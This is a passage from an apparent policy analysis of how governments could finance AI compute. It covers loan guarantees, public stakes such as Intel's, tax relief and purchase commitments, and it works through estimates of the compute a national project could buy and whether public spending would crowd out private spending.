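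| Support | Who loses if AI revenue disappoints | What the US accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Taxpayers, after the sale of the borrower's assets | Expected loss, when the government pays out the loan |
| Loan guarantee | Taxpayers, up to the share the guarantee covers | Expected loss, when the lender pays out the loan |
| Equity stake | Taxpayers and other shareholders, before any lender | Full purchase price, as spending |
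| Tax credit | Investors, though the government has already given up the revenue | Mostly lower tax receipts, with no yearly vote |
| Purchase commitment | Taxpayers if they no longer need the product, the company if it can't deliver | A commitment at signing, then spending on delivery |

### A $100 billion loan with and without a guarantee

The saving from a guarantee depends on what the borrower would otherwise pay, and data-centre companies pay very different rates. 赵's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* reports that in September 2026 investors demanded 9.25% on a $1.1 billion bond for a data centre in Virginia whose only tenant will be CoreWeave. The bond was rated three steps below investment grade, and other debt with that rating paid about 2.7 percentage points less. The best-rated data-centre bonds yielded nearly 7% in late October, according to the German market report *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026).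 Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% in early December, while the company expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on a loan backed by Nvidia chips.

A borrower with a full federal guarantee would pay little more interest than the government does. Waters reports in *It's Already Happening* that the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was approaching 5.6% in October, and shorter loans usually cost less. This example therefore assumes an interest rate of 5.25% with a guarantee and 9.25% without one. The borrower borrows $100 billion for ten years and repays the principal at the end. It has a 20% chance of defaulting, in which case selling its assets would recover half the debt.

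| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest | $9.25 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Expected loss to lenders | $10 billion | none |
| Expected loss to taxpayers | none | $10 billion |
| Cost in the federal budget | none | about $8 billion |

The expected loss is $100 billion × 20% × 50% = $10 billion. If a default would come after five years on average, discounting at 5% a year reduces this to $7.8 billion, which is the budget cost if the borrower pays no fee. This cost is far below the loan's face value because the borrower will probably repay, and the data centre would still be worth something if it didn't. The government's actual loss, however, will be either nothing or about $50 billion. It could be larger, since AI chips age quickly and a default would probably come when nobody else wanted them. If asset sales recovered only a fifth of the debt, the expected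 loss before discounting would be $16 billion.

Saving $4 billion a year in interest for ten years has a present value of about $31 billion, four times the guarantee's $7.8 billion budget cost. Private lenders charge an extra four percentage points a year for a loan that, on these assumptions, loses an average of one point a year. They might think default is much more likely than assumed here. If the whole four points covered expected losses, the chance of default within ten years would be about 57%. Lenders also want compensation for the risk that many AI loans will fail together in a slump. A guarantee moves that risk to taxpayers, but the official budget method leaves out the price of bearing it. The Congressional Budget Office also publishes "fair-value" estimates that include this price, and on that basis the guarantee would cost closer to $31 billion.

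### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment when nobody knows how long AI data centres will last, and that guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" (AFP, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025). She retracted the remark after an outcry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025).

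Altman's denial did not rule out other kinds of help. Republic World's *OpenAI Seeks Government Loan Guarantees for Chip Plants, Not Data Centers* (2025) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had discussed federal guarantees for chip factories. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that the company had also asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. In an interview published the same week, Altman said he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", Common Dreams reported. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration for assurances that it would not use taxpayers' money to prop up OpenAI or its competitors.

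OpenAI has since looked for a private guarantor. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion to help OpenAI lease a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, according to Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost?*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The guarantees would cover the lease and construction debt, but the chips would need separate financing. A guarantee from Nvidia is worth less to lenders than one from the government, because a slump in AI would hurt Nvidia too.

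The government still has a large role in the Ohio project, though almost none of its influence would show up as federal spending on AI. The campus would stand on federal land and get power from a $33 billion gas-fired project that Japan agreed to finance in return for lower US tariffs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been helping to decide which companies get the electricity. The planned capacity is more than five times what OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025, although the first phase, of about 0.8 gigawatts, isn't due until 2028.

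An open guarantee for a developer has become politically harder. In October, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution against rescuing AI companies. Casar's draft text (2026) rejects both additional funds and "exceptional regulatory support" for companies nearing insolvency because of AI losses. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar measure, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the House resolution would be nonbinding and would leave agencies' existing lending powers in place.

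### Loans for the power supply

The Energy Department has the largest of these powers. Its lending office can commit more than $300 billion across four programmes, according to Mondaq's *DOE’s New Strategic Plan Sets An Expansive Course For Energy Dominance Financing*. Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History* reports that the biggest programme has a ceiling of $250 billion and that Congress gave it another $1 billion in 2025 for expected losses and running costs. That is 0.4% of the ceiling, so the office could lend the full amount with that funding only if the loans were extremely safe or the borrowers paid fees to cover the expected losses.

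The department's largest borrower is fairly safe. In February 2026 the department agreed to lend up to $26.54 billion to two utilities owned by Southern Company, for gas plants, nuclear upgrades and power lines. It expects Southern to save over $300 million a year in interest, equivalent to cutting the interest rate by about 1.1 percentage points. That reduction is much smaller than in the data-centre example because a regulated utility with millions of customers can already borrow cheaply.

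Data centres are only one of the reasons for most of these loans. A loan of up to $3.26 billion will fund about 100 transmission projects in Texas that also serve oil and gas fields and factories, according to Rigzone's *AEP Texas Secures $3.26B DOE Loan* (2026). The $1 billion loan made in November 2025 to restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is more closely tied to data centres. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page says the plant's 835 megawatts will power them and help the country win "the AI race". In September 2026 the department agreed to lend up to $1.9 billion to restart another nuclear plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026). Microsoft had agreed to buy Crane's power, and Google most of Duane Arnold's, before the loans closed. Both restarts would probably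 have gone ahead without the loans, at a somewhat higher cost.

New reactors will take much longer. AP's *Trump Administration Announces $17.5 Billion in Loans* (2026) describes loans to buy parts for ten large reactors, which would start supplying power in the mid-2030s. The Energy Department thinks the loans could save up to three years, but the electricity would still come too late for AI developers' current plans.

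If AI revenue is lower than expected, the utilities can sell the power to someone else, or regulators may let them recover the cost from households. Taxpayers therefore face less risk than they would on a loan for a data centre full of chips.

### Intel and public stakes in AI companies

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, most or all of which Intel had already won in grants. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Intel received $5.7 billion at closing, and that up to $3.2 billion more depended on its work making secure chips for the government. The original grants had required Intel to finish buildings or reach production targets before being paid. The new deal dropped those conditions for the accelerated money, so Intel got its cash sooner and the government got shares for little new public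 money.

Intel had limited freedom to refuse the government's offer. A Commerce Department lawyer warned the company on a call that refusing could have consequences, according to notes cited in a shareholder's lawsuit. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

The Intel stake has been very profitable on paper, worth about $36 billion by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), and later $42 billion. Both the gain and the risk are hard to find in public accounts, because budget rules treat a share purchase as one-time spending and provide little means of tracking returns. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, summarising a Fortune investigation, reports that at least four agencies hold the government's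 stakes and none keeps a full list. The government can also lose money on shares, as it did after the 2008 crisis, when it put nearly $50 billion into General Motors and lost about $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

The 2026 proposals for stakes in AI developers would not necessarily give those companies any money. Thubron (2026) reported in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that officials were discussing in June whether developers might hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to the public. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake, worth over $42 billion at its valuation then. But a company that gives away shares gets no extra money for training. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, proposing a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. That could shrink training budgets, because investors would worry about a second tax.

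A donated stake could still affect AI budgets indirectly. The government would have a financial reason to rescue the company in a crisis, and lenders who expected a rescue would charge less interest. No agreement had emerged by the autumn. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick had preferred different uses for the shares, and that most of the industry disliked the idea. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump answered "I might" when asked around the start of October about taking stakes in the two companies.

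### Tax relief

OpenAI also asked that data centres qualify for federal manufacturing incentives. The main one returns 35% of the cost of a chip factory. For a $100 billion data centre, it would cost the government $35 billion, more than four times the recorded cost of the guarantee. The owner would keep the money even if the project failed.

US companies already get a smaller tax benefit on AI equipment. Since 2025 they have been able to deduct the full cost of chips and servers from taxable profit in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over about six years. On $100 billion of equipment, a profitable company paying the 21% corporate rate owes about $17 billion less tax in the first year. It owes more in later years, so its lasting benefit comes only from paying later, which is worth about $2 billion at a 6% interest rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have little profit to deduct from,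 but the cloud companies that rent them chips are profitable and can use the deduction.

### Purchase commitments and Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Companies usually wait for trial results before building production lines, because a failed vaccine makes the lines nearly worthless. The government wanted manufacturing to start during the trials, so it promised in advance to buy doses.

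In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. Pfizer paid for its own development and bore the risk of failure, while the government bore the risk that demand would disappear. Moderna got nearly $1 billion for development as well as an order of about $1.5 billion, so taxpayers shared the scientific risk. Regulators authorised both vaccines that December. The government also backed vaccines that came late or never reached American patients, including AstraZeneca's.

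It's hard to say how many months the commitments saved, because years of earlier research on the technology also helped, as did high infection rates, which produced trial results quickly. But the orders clearly made it safer for companies to invest in production early.

A similar purchase commitment would do less for frontier developers in 2026. Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve. A commitment might do more for companies that make chips, memory or power equipment, which hesitate to build factories because the boom could end before the factories open. It could also keep data-centre construction going through a slump. The European Union plans to make this type of commitment by buying computing time from its gigafactories, but private investors have still been slow to bid.

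### The case for and against

Economists who favour supporting new technology often argue that inventors capture only a small part of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of it since the Second World War. If AI is similar, investors will spend less on it than would be best for society. But the argument also depends on AI's harms. Someone who thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely could accept Nordhaus's estimate and still oppose a subsidy.

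The other main argument is that capital markets may refuse to finance the next increase in scale, even if it would pay off. 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that several large banks have become more cautious about data-centre loans, and that borrowing costs on some projects are close to the 12% return those projects need. But no major deal had collapsed by October, and AI companies had issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026 by the start of December, according to Reuters. The premium investors demanded from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had barely risen. Lenders seem to be distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers, as they should.

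A government loan guarantee would give lenders little reason to check whether a data centre could earn enough to repay them. Owners would keep the profits while passing much of the loss to taxpayers, a problem economists call moral hazard. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* makes this argument from the right and compares the situation to the bank rescues of 2008. It cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return. If they fall far short, guarantees will have prolonged a bubble and made the losses larger. The government can reduce the problem by guaranteeing only part of a loan, charging a fee and making owners put in more of their own money, but each of these measures also makes the guarantee less useful to borrowers.

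Favouritism is harder to prevent by design. An official who decides which company gets a guarantee or a power supply can reward political friends, and a government that owns shares in one developer also regulates that developer's competitors. The Intel case suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse a government stake.

As some critics point out, a government can help AI companies a great deal through decisions that never appear in a budget. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* counts looser regulation and faster permits for data centres as part of a bailout. That stretches the word, since a permit doesn't repay anyone's losses.

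### How much direct spending leaves out

Counting only direct spending can therefore understate a state's influence on training budgets, potentially by a lot. In the loan example, the $7.8 billion budget cost gives the borrower a benefit worth about $31 billion if private lenders would have made the loan anyway. If they would have refused, it makes possible $100 billion of data centres, about 13 times the budget cost. The $29.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI Arsenal could support nearly $380 billion of such loans if it were used as credit subsidy, enough for about 10 gigawatts of data centres.

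The United States was providing much less in 2026. If companies bought $500 billion of qualifying AI equipment that year, the faster tax deduction was worth about $10 billion to them. The interest savings on the Energy Department's loans probably come to less than $500 million a year, and much of that benefits ordinary electricity customers. Together, the two equal about 1% of the industry's capital spending. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the industry's chips, so their identifiable benefit is likely under $5 billion a year, including the benefit from computing used to serve users. The government's influence over land and power in Ohio could be worth more, but nobody can estimate its value reliably until the campus is running.

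## How much compute a national project could buy

Public money would buy much more compute, but probably not as quickly as the third premise assumes. At late-2026 prices, three years of spending at 0.8% of GDP, Berg and Ho's figure for NASA's peak, would pay for about 42 million H100-equivalents. Those chips could train a single model with roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 3,000 times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. But a project funded in early 2027 probably couldn't start a run of that size before 2030, because data centres, memory chips and power plants take years to build. Gathering chips that companies already own would be faster, but it would depend more on legal powers than on money.

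### The commission's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's projection

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, but gave no budget, size or deadline for it. The report asked Congress for funding and multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would let them order equipment without waiting for each annual budget. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI equipment, the highest priority in US defence purchasing. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

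Earlier in 2024, Aschenbrenner had projected how large training clusters might become in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of Situational Awareness. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and assumed that the largest training cluster would grow about threefold a year. The last column of the table gives the largest known data centre near each date, from Epoch AI and its *Trends in AI*.

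| Year | Projected H100-equivalents | Projected cost | Projected power | Largest known data centre (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 0.01 GW | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW | 100,000 (Colossus, September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.5 million (Colossus 2, November 2026) |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028) |
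| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | |

The projection has been accurate so far, but known plans for 2028 fall short of it. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, well above the 3.7 million planned for Hyperion. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2019 to 2025 and projected a much smaller machine for 2030, equal to about 20 million H100s, with hardware costing $200 billion.

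Aschenbrenner expected companies to pay for most of this growth, and thought the trillion-dollar cluster might need a national consortium. So far companies have paid for all of the growth. A government project would therefore have to be very large to stand out from company projects.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large the commission's proposed project could be by the end of 2027 if political support and money were plentiful and only physical limits constrained it. Their first calculation has four steps.

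1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on computing hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and that improves by 30% a year. Over three years the project gets 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, or about 17 million H100-equivalents.
3. The chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. They also work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers used to rate them but let them calculate twice as fast. The useful speed is 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second.
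4. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That would be about 300 times the largest run known at the time, xAI's Grok 3, which Berg and Ho estimated at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The estimate's arithmetic is right, but its schedule was always very tight. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start by mid-September, so the government would have had about 26 months after the estimate was published to spend three annual budgets and get every chip working.

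Berg and Ho's second calculation involves no new public money. They estimated that the AI hardware already in the United States was worth $99 billion after depreciation, and that companies would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on more. If the government gathered nearly all of this hardware, old and new, the project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. Most of those chips did not exist yet, so the government would mainly be taking over future purchases.

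Berg and Ho convert the 27 million chips to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which seems too high. The assumptions from the first calculation (40% utilisation, 8-bit numbers and 100 days) give 1.9 × 10²⁹, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require about 64% utilisation. The lower figure also matches their headline claim of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, so the higher one looks like loose rounding and doesn't affect their main conclusion.

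### New money and consolidation

The two calculations give similar answers for different policies. In the first, the government buys 17 million H100-equivalents and companies keep control of their own chips. In the second, which Berg and Ho call consolidation, the government buys no additional chips and brings companies' chips under one project. A government could do both and have 44 million H100-equivalents, but only if its purchases didn't displace private ones.

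Consolidation has a large effect because the existing chips are divided among several developers. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They think a national project could speed up scaling by two years, with consolidation accounting for about one of them. Epoch AI later estimated that the five leading developers together were using 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone, which implies a slightly smaller gain.

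The government could rent those chips if their owners agreed. Compute rents for $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, the five developers' chips would use nearly 7 gigawatts, so renting them would cost about $70 billion to $90 billion a year, or less than 0.3% of GDP. The actual price would be higher because the developers would be giving up their businesses. OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT if the project took all its chips, and taking only the chips it uses for research would provide about half of OpenAI's compute.

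By late 2026 the United States had much more compute for a national project to gather than Berg and Ho had expected. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's trend, they added another 33 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. That implies about 38 million H100-equivalents in the country by the end of 2026, of which perhaps 30 million are running. Even without a national project, companies have thus passed the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027.

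If the government could use all 30 million chips for 100 days, it could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It would have to deal with only a few owners, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the chips are spread over many sites, and they include Nvidia, Google and Amazon designs that need different software, so training one model on all of them would be a very hard engineering problem. For more than three months, it would also stop nearly every AI service that runs in the United States. A government might accept that in a war, but a more realistic project would take a fraction of the chips.

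### The power estimate

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start with 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip, and add 10% for cooling and other overheads. They assume that new chips do 40% more work per watt each year, which roughly halves the average power per H100-equivalent. This gives 18.5 gigawatts, which they multiply by 0.4 because the chips run at 40% utilisation.

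At 40% utilisation, power demand falls by much less than 60%, because chips still use electricity while they wait for data, and so do the memory and network that move the data.

Colossus's 200,000 H100-generation chips needed about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts each. Berg and Ho's method gives 280 megawatts without the 0.4 factor and 112 megawatts with it. A newer and larger sample also suggests that the estimate with the factor is too low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need more than 18 gigawatts.

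A training run keeps nearly all its chips busy day and night. If it draws 80% of the rated power, the project needs about 15 gigawatts. An August 2024 Epoch AI report on the limits to AI scaling could also be used to support a factor of 0.4, since it cited experts who thought data centres used 40% to 50% of their rated power on average. But most of those were ordinary data centres, with spare equipment and traffic that rises and falls during the day. The report also allows more for supporting equipment, at 1,700 watts per H100, which would raise the full-load figure to about 22 gigawatts.

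The correction matters most for a project at a single site. Berg and Ho argue that 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants, due in 2027, could supply the whole project. That would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. They also suggest expanding one of two large planned sites with electricity from nearby plants. At 7.4 gigawatts, this would take 2% or 3% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, it would take about 10% of Texas's or 29% of Pennsylvania's. They write that local people would barely notice, which might be true at 7.4 gigawatts but not at 18.5.

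The cost would still be manageable. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, so 18.5 gigawatts might cost $20 billion, under 3% of the project's three-year budget. The difficulty would be getting that much equipment and grid capacity to one place in time.

A project limited to 7.4 gigawatts could run about 11 million H100-equivalents, which would reach 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days and the full 1.9 × 10²⁹ in 250 days. Epoch AI reports that many training runs already last more than 100 days, but expects their length to grow more slowly because methods improve so fast that developers don't want to commit to one design for long. Spreading the run over several sites would avoid most of the power problem, since companies have to find electricity for their chips anyway. The error therefore seriously weakens the case for one giant cluster but affects the estimate of total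 compute much less.

### The estimate at late-2026 prices

Compute has become much cheaper since Berg and Ho made their estimate. Their figures imply a cost of about $57,000 per H100-equivalent in the first year, including buildings and power. A reasonable figure for late 2026 is $25,000, and two methods support it.

Dividing the cost of a data centre by its computing capacity gives about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. A gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, and the largest site, which Epoch AI describes as approaching a gigawatt, holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Chip prices give a similar figure. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of that year bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, so an H100-equivalent cost about $11,000 for the chip alone. Aschenbrenner estimates that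 chips are about half the cost of a cluster, which brings the total to around $23,000.

The table uses $25,000, GDP of $33 trillion and Berg and Ho's other assumptions, including a 30% yearly improvement in what a dollar buys.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Training run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest single site | 1.5 million | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Five leading developers' chips, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 4 × 10²⁸ |
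| New spending of 0.4% of GDP ($132 billion) for one year | 5.3 million | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| The same for three years | 21 million | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| New spending of 0.8% of GDP ($264 billion) for three years | 42 million | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| All AI chips running in the United States, end of 2026 | 30 million | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The same share of GDP now buys about two and a half times as much compute as in Berg and Ho's calculation. This result is fairly sensitive to prices. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as in Epoch AI's more recent trend, the 42 million would rise to about 50 million. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and if purchase prices rose as much and stayed there, the project would get about 32 million. At 0.8% of GDP, the first year's order would equal about a third of the chips sold worldwide in 2026, and an order that large would push prices up.

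At $38 billion per gigawatt, spending 0.8% of GDP a year for three years would buy about 21 gigawatts. A project of that size looked enormous in 2025, but it is now smaller than one company's stated plan. OpenAI told investors in a memo that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, though OpenAI may well miss that target.

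### The runs that companies have made since

Companies could now do far larger training runs than Anthropic usually does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Colossus 2 could do 100 times 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

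Before this disclosure, anyone extrapolating from past growth would have expected much larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, the largest runs would have reached about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Anthropic's figures don't rule out runs that large. "Most" leaves room for a few larger models, and McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see its competitors' numbers and believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

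At least one leading developer had access to far more compute than it chose to use for a typical model. A national project might well do the same, so 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP is better read as an estimate of the compute it could use than as a forecast of how much it would use to train a model.

### What money cannot hurry

A government that ordered 10 million H100-equivalents tomorrow would depend on a handful of companies. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that the most expensive component is a fast type of memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In December 2025, a Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply as the worst in 25 years.

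Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, were the two tightest constraints on chip supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* notes that production of both is hard to expand quickly because it needs expensive plants and highly skilled workers. Public money could pay for new plants, but a plant that takes three years to build and equip adds nothing to the chip supply during that time. New chip designs also take time to arrive. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

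Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Colossus took just over four months, but it was less than a third of that size. A project that received its first money in early 2027 could open its first large sites in early 2029, and the sites paid for in its third year might open in 2031. The Pentagon has been slow to commit its earlier reconciliation money, which suggests that a government could easily take longer.

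Electricity would probably take the longest to secure. Epoch AI reported in August 2024 that the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, and estimated that a developer willing to pay for new plants would need to plan three to five years ahead. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic. He calculates that 100 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, that 40 drilling rigs could open up enough gas to fuel them in less than a year, and that efficient gas plants take about two years to build. The fuel does seem to be available, but his two years start only once the builder has its turbines, and new orders have to wait behind earlier ones. Transformers and switchgear are scarce too. Tangermann, citing Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron, reported in April 2026 that about half of the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation,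 largely because of shortages of electrical parts.

The project would also need time for trial runs. Developers increase the size of their runs in stages because problems that don't appear in a small run can ruin a large one. A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be roughly 700 times the size of Grok 3's. If the project scaled up in three steps, each with 100 days of training and two months of analysis, they would take about 16 months in total. Some of that work could happen during construction. Berg and Ho point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took longer and needed much more human effort than the company expected.

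GPT-4.5 also shows how a developer can use its compute on the wrong kind of training. It predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on an index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3, according to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI had given o3 much more training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A project that committed all its compute to one giant run like GPT-4.5's would have missed that improvement.

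Training data might also run short. Epoch AI's August 2024 report estimated that the data available by 2030 would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP is near the bottom of this range, so the project might need large amounts of data generated by other AI models.

### What the government could order

The commission's DX rating gets its legal force from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require American companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. It also lets the government pay for new production capacity through grants, loans and purchase commitments. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority, called AAA, and officials used the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Berg and Ho.

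Priority under the Defense Production Act would help an AI project most with goods that American companies make and other customers are waiting for, such as Nvidia's chips, Micron's memory, and some gas turbines and transformers. It could shorten the project's wait by months or years. But the act doesn't bind TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML abroad. Nvidia could be required to give the government a larger share of its chips, but it can't make TSMC produce more.

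The act no longer lets the government requisition power plants, contrary to what Berg and Ho write, because its provision for seizing property expired in 1953. The remaining powers let the government decide who gets scarce goods first and, in some circumstances, direct how companies allocate them. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

Taking over companies' data centres would need stronger legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise the government to take over AI compute, and might do so quickly in a war, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners fairly. If the companies agreed, the government could get much of the same result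 through the multiyear contracts that the commission recommended.

The government has more freedom over land and permits. It can offer federal sites, as it has for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, and speed up its own environmental reviews. These measures help where paperwork is the main delay, and they are the only ones discussed here that could allow more data centres to be built without taking equipment from other buyers. A DX rating only moves the government to the front of the queue, so a company that was about to receive the same chips has to wait.

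## Whether public money adds to private spending or replaces it

A government could buy millions of AI chips without adding many to the world's supply. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, could not meet demand in 2026, so a large public order for delivery in 2027 would mostly take chips that companies would otherwise have bought. An order for delivery in 2030 would add far more, because suppliers would have time to expand. The argument's fourth premise requires high additionality, the share of public spending that pays for compute nobody would otherwise have built. The opposite is crowding out, in which public spending replaces private spending, often by raising prices.

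Whether a government order for chips adds to private spending or replaces it depends on how much more suppliers can provide. If they have spare supply, such as idle production lines or unsold servers, they can fill the order without turning other customers away. If supply is fixed, the government can get chips only by outbidding companies or going ahead of them in the queue. Chip supply usually expands with a delay, so a large order crowds companies out at first, while higher prices lead suppliers to build plants that start producing a few years later.

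### A $250 billion order in a $1 trillion market

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and a government adds $250 billion, close to the yearly budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. Assume that companies keep spending $1 trillion whatever happens to prices, so they get less compute when prices rise. Let P be the price of compute and Q the amount supplied, both equal to 1 before the government arrives. A simple supply curve is:

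Q = P^e

Here e is the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. Total spending is now 1.25 times what it was, so P × Q = 1.25. Combining the two equations gives:

P = 1.25^(1/(1 + e)) and Q = 1.25^(e/(1 + e))

The table values compute at the original price.

| Supply | Elasticity | Price | Government gets | Companies lose | Net addition | Extra profit for suppliers |
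|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | +25% | $200 billion | $200 billion | none | $250 billion |
| Moderately responsive | 1 | +12% | $224 billion | $106 billion | $118 billion | $125 billion |
| Fully responsive | unlimited | no change | $250 billion | nothing | $250 billion | none |

If supply is fixed, suppliers collect another $250 billion for the same output. If supply is moderately responsive, half of the government's money covers the cost of producing more and the other half becomes profit. Most of that profit would go to Nvidia and the makers of memory and other scarce parts. Companies that already own chips would also gain, because they could charge more to rent them out. Developers that rent chips would pay more as their contracts came up for renewal.

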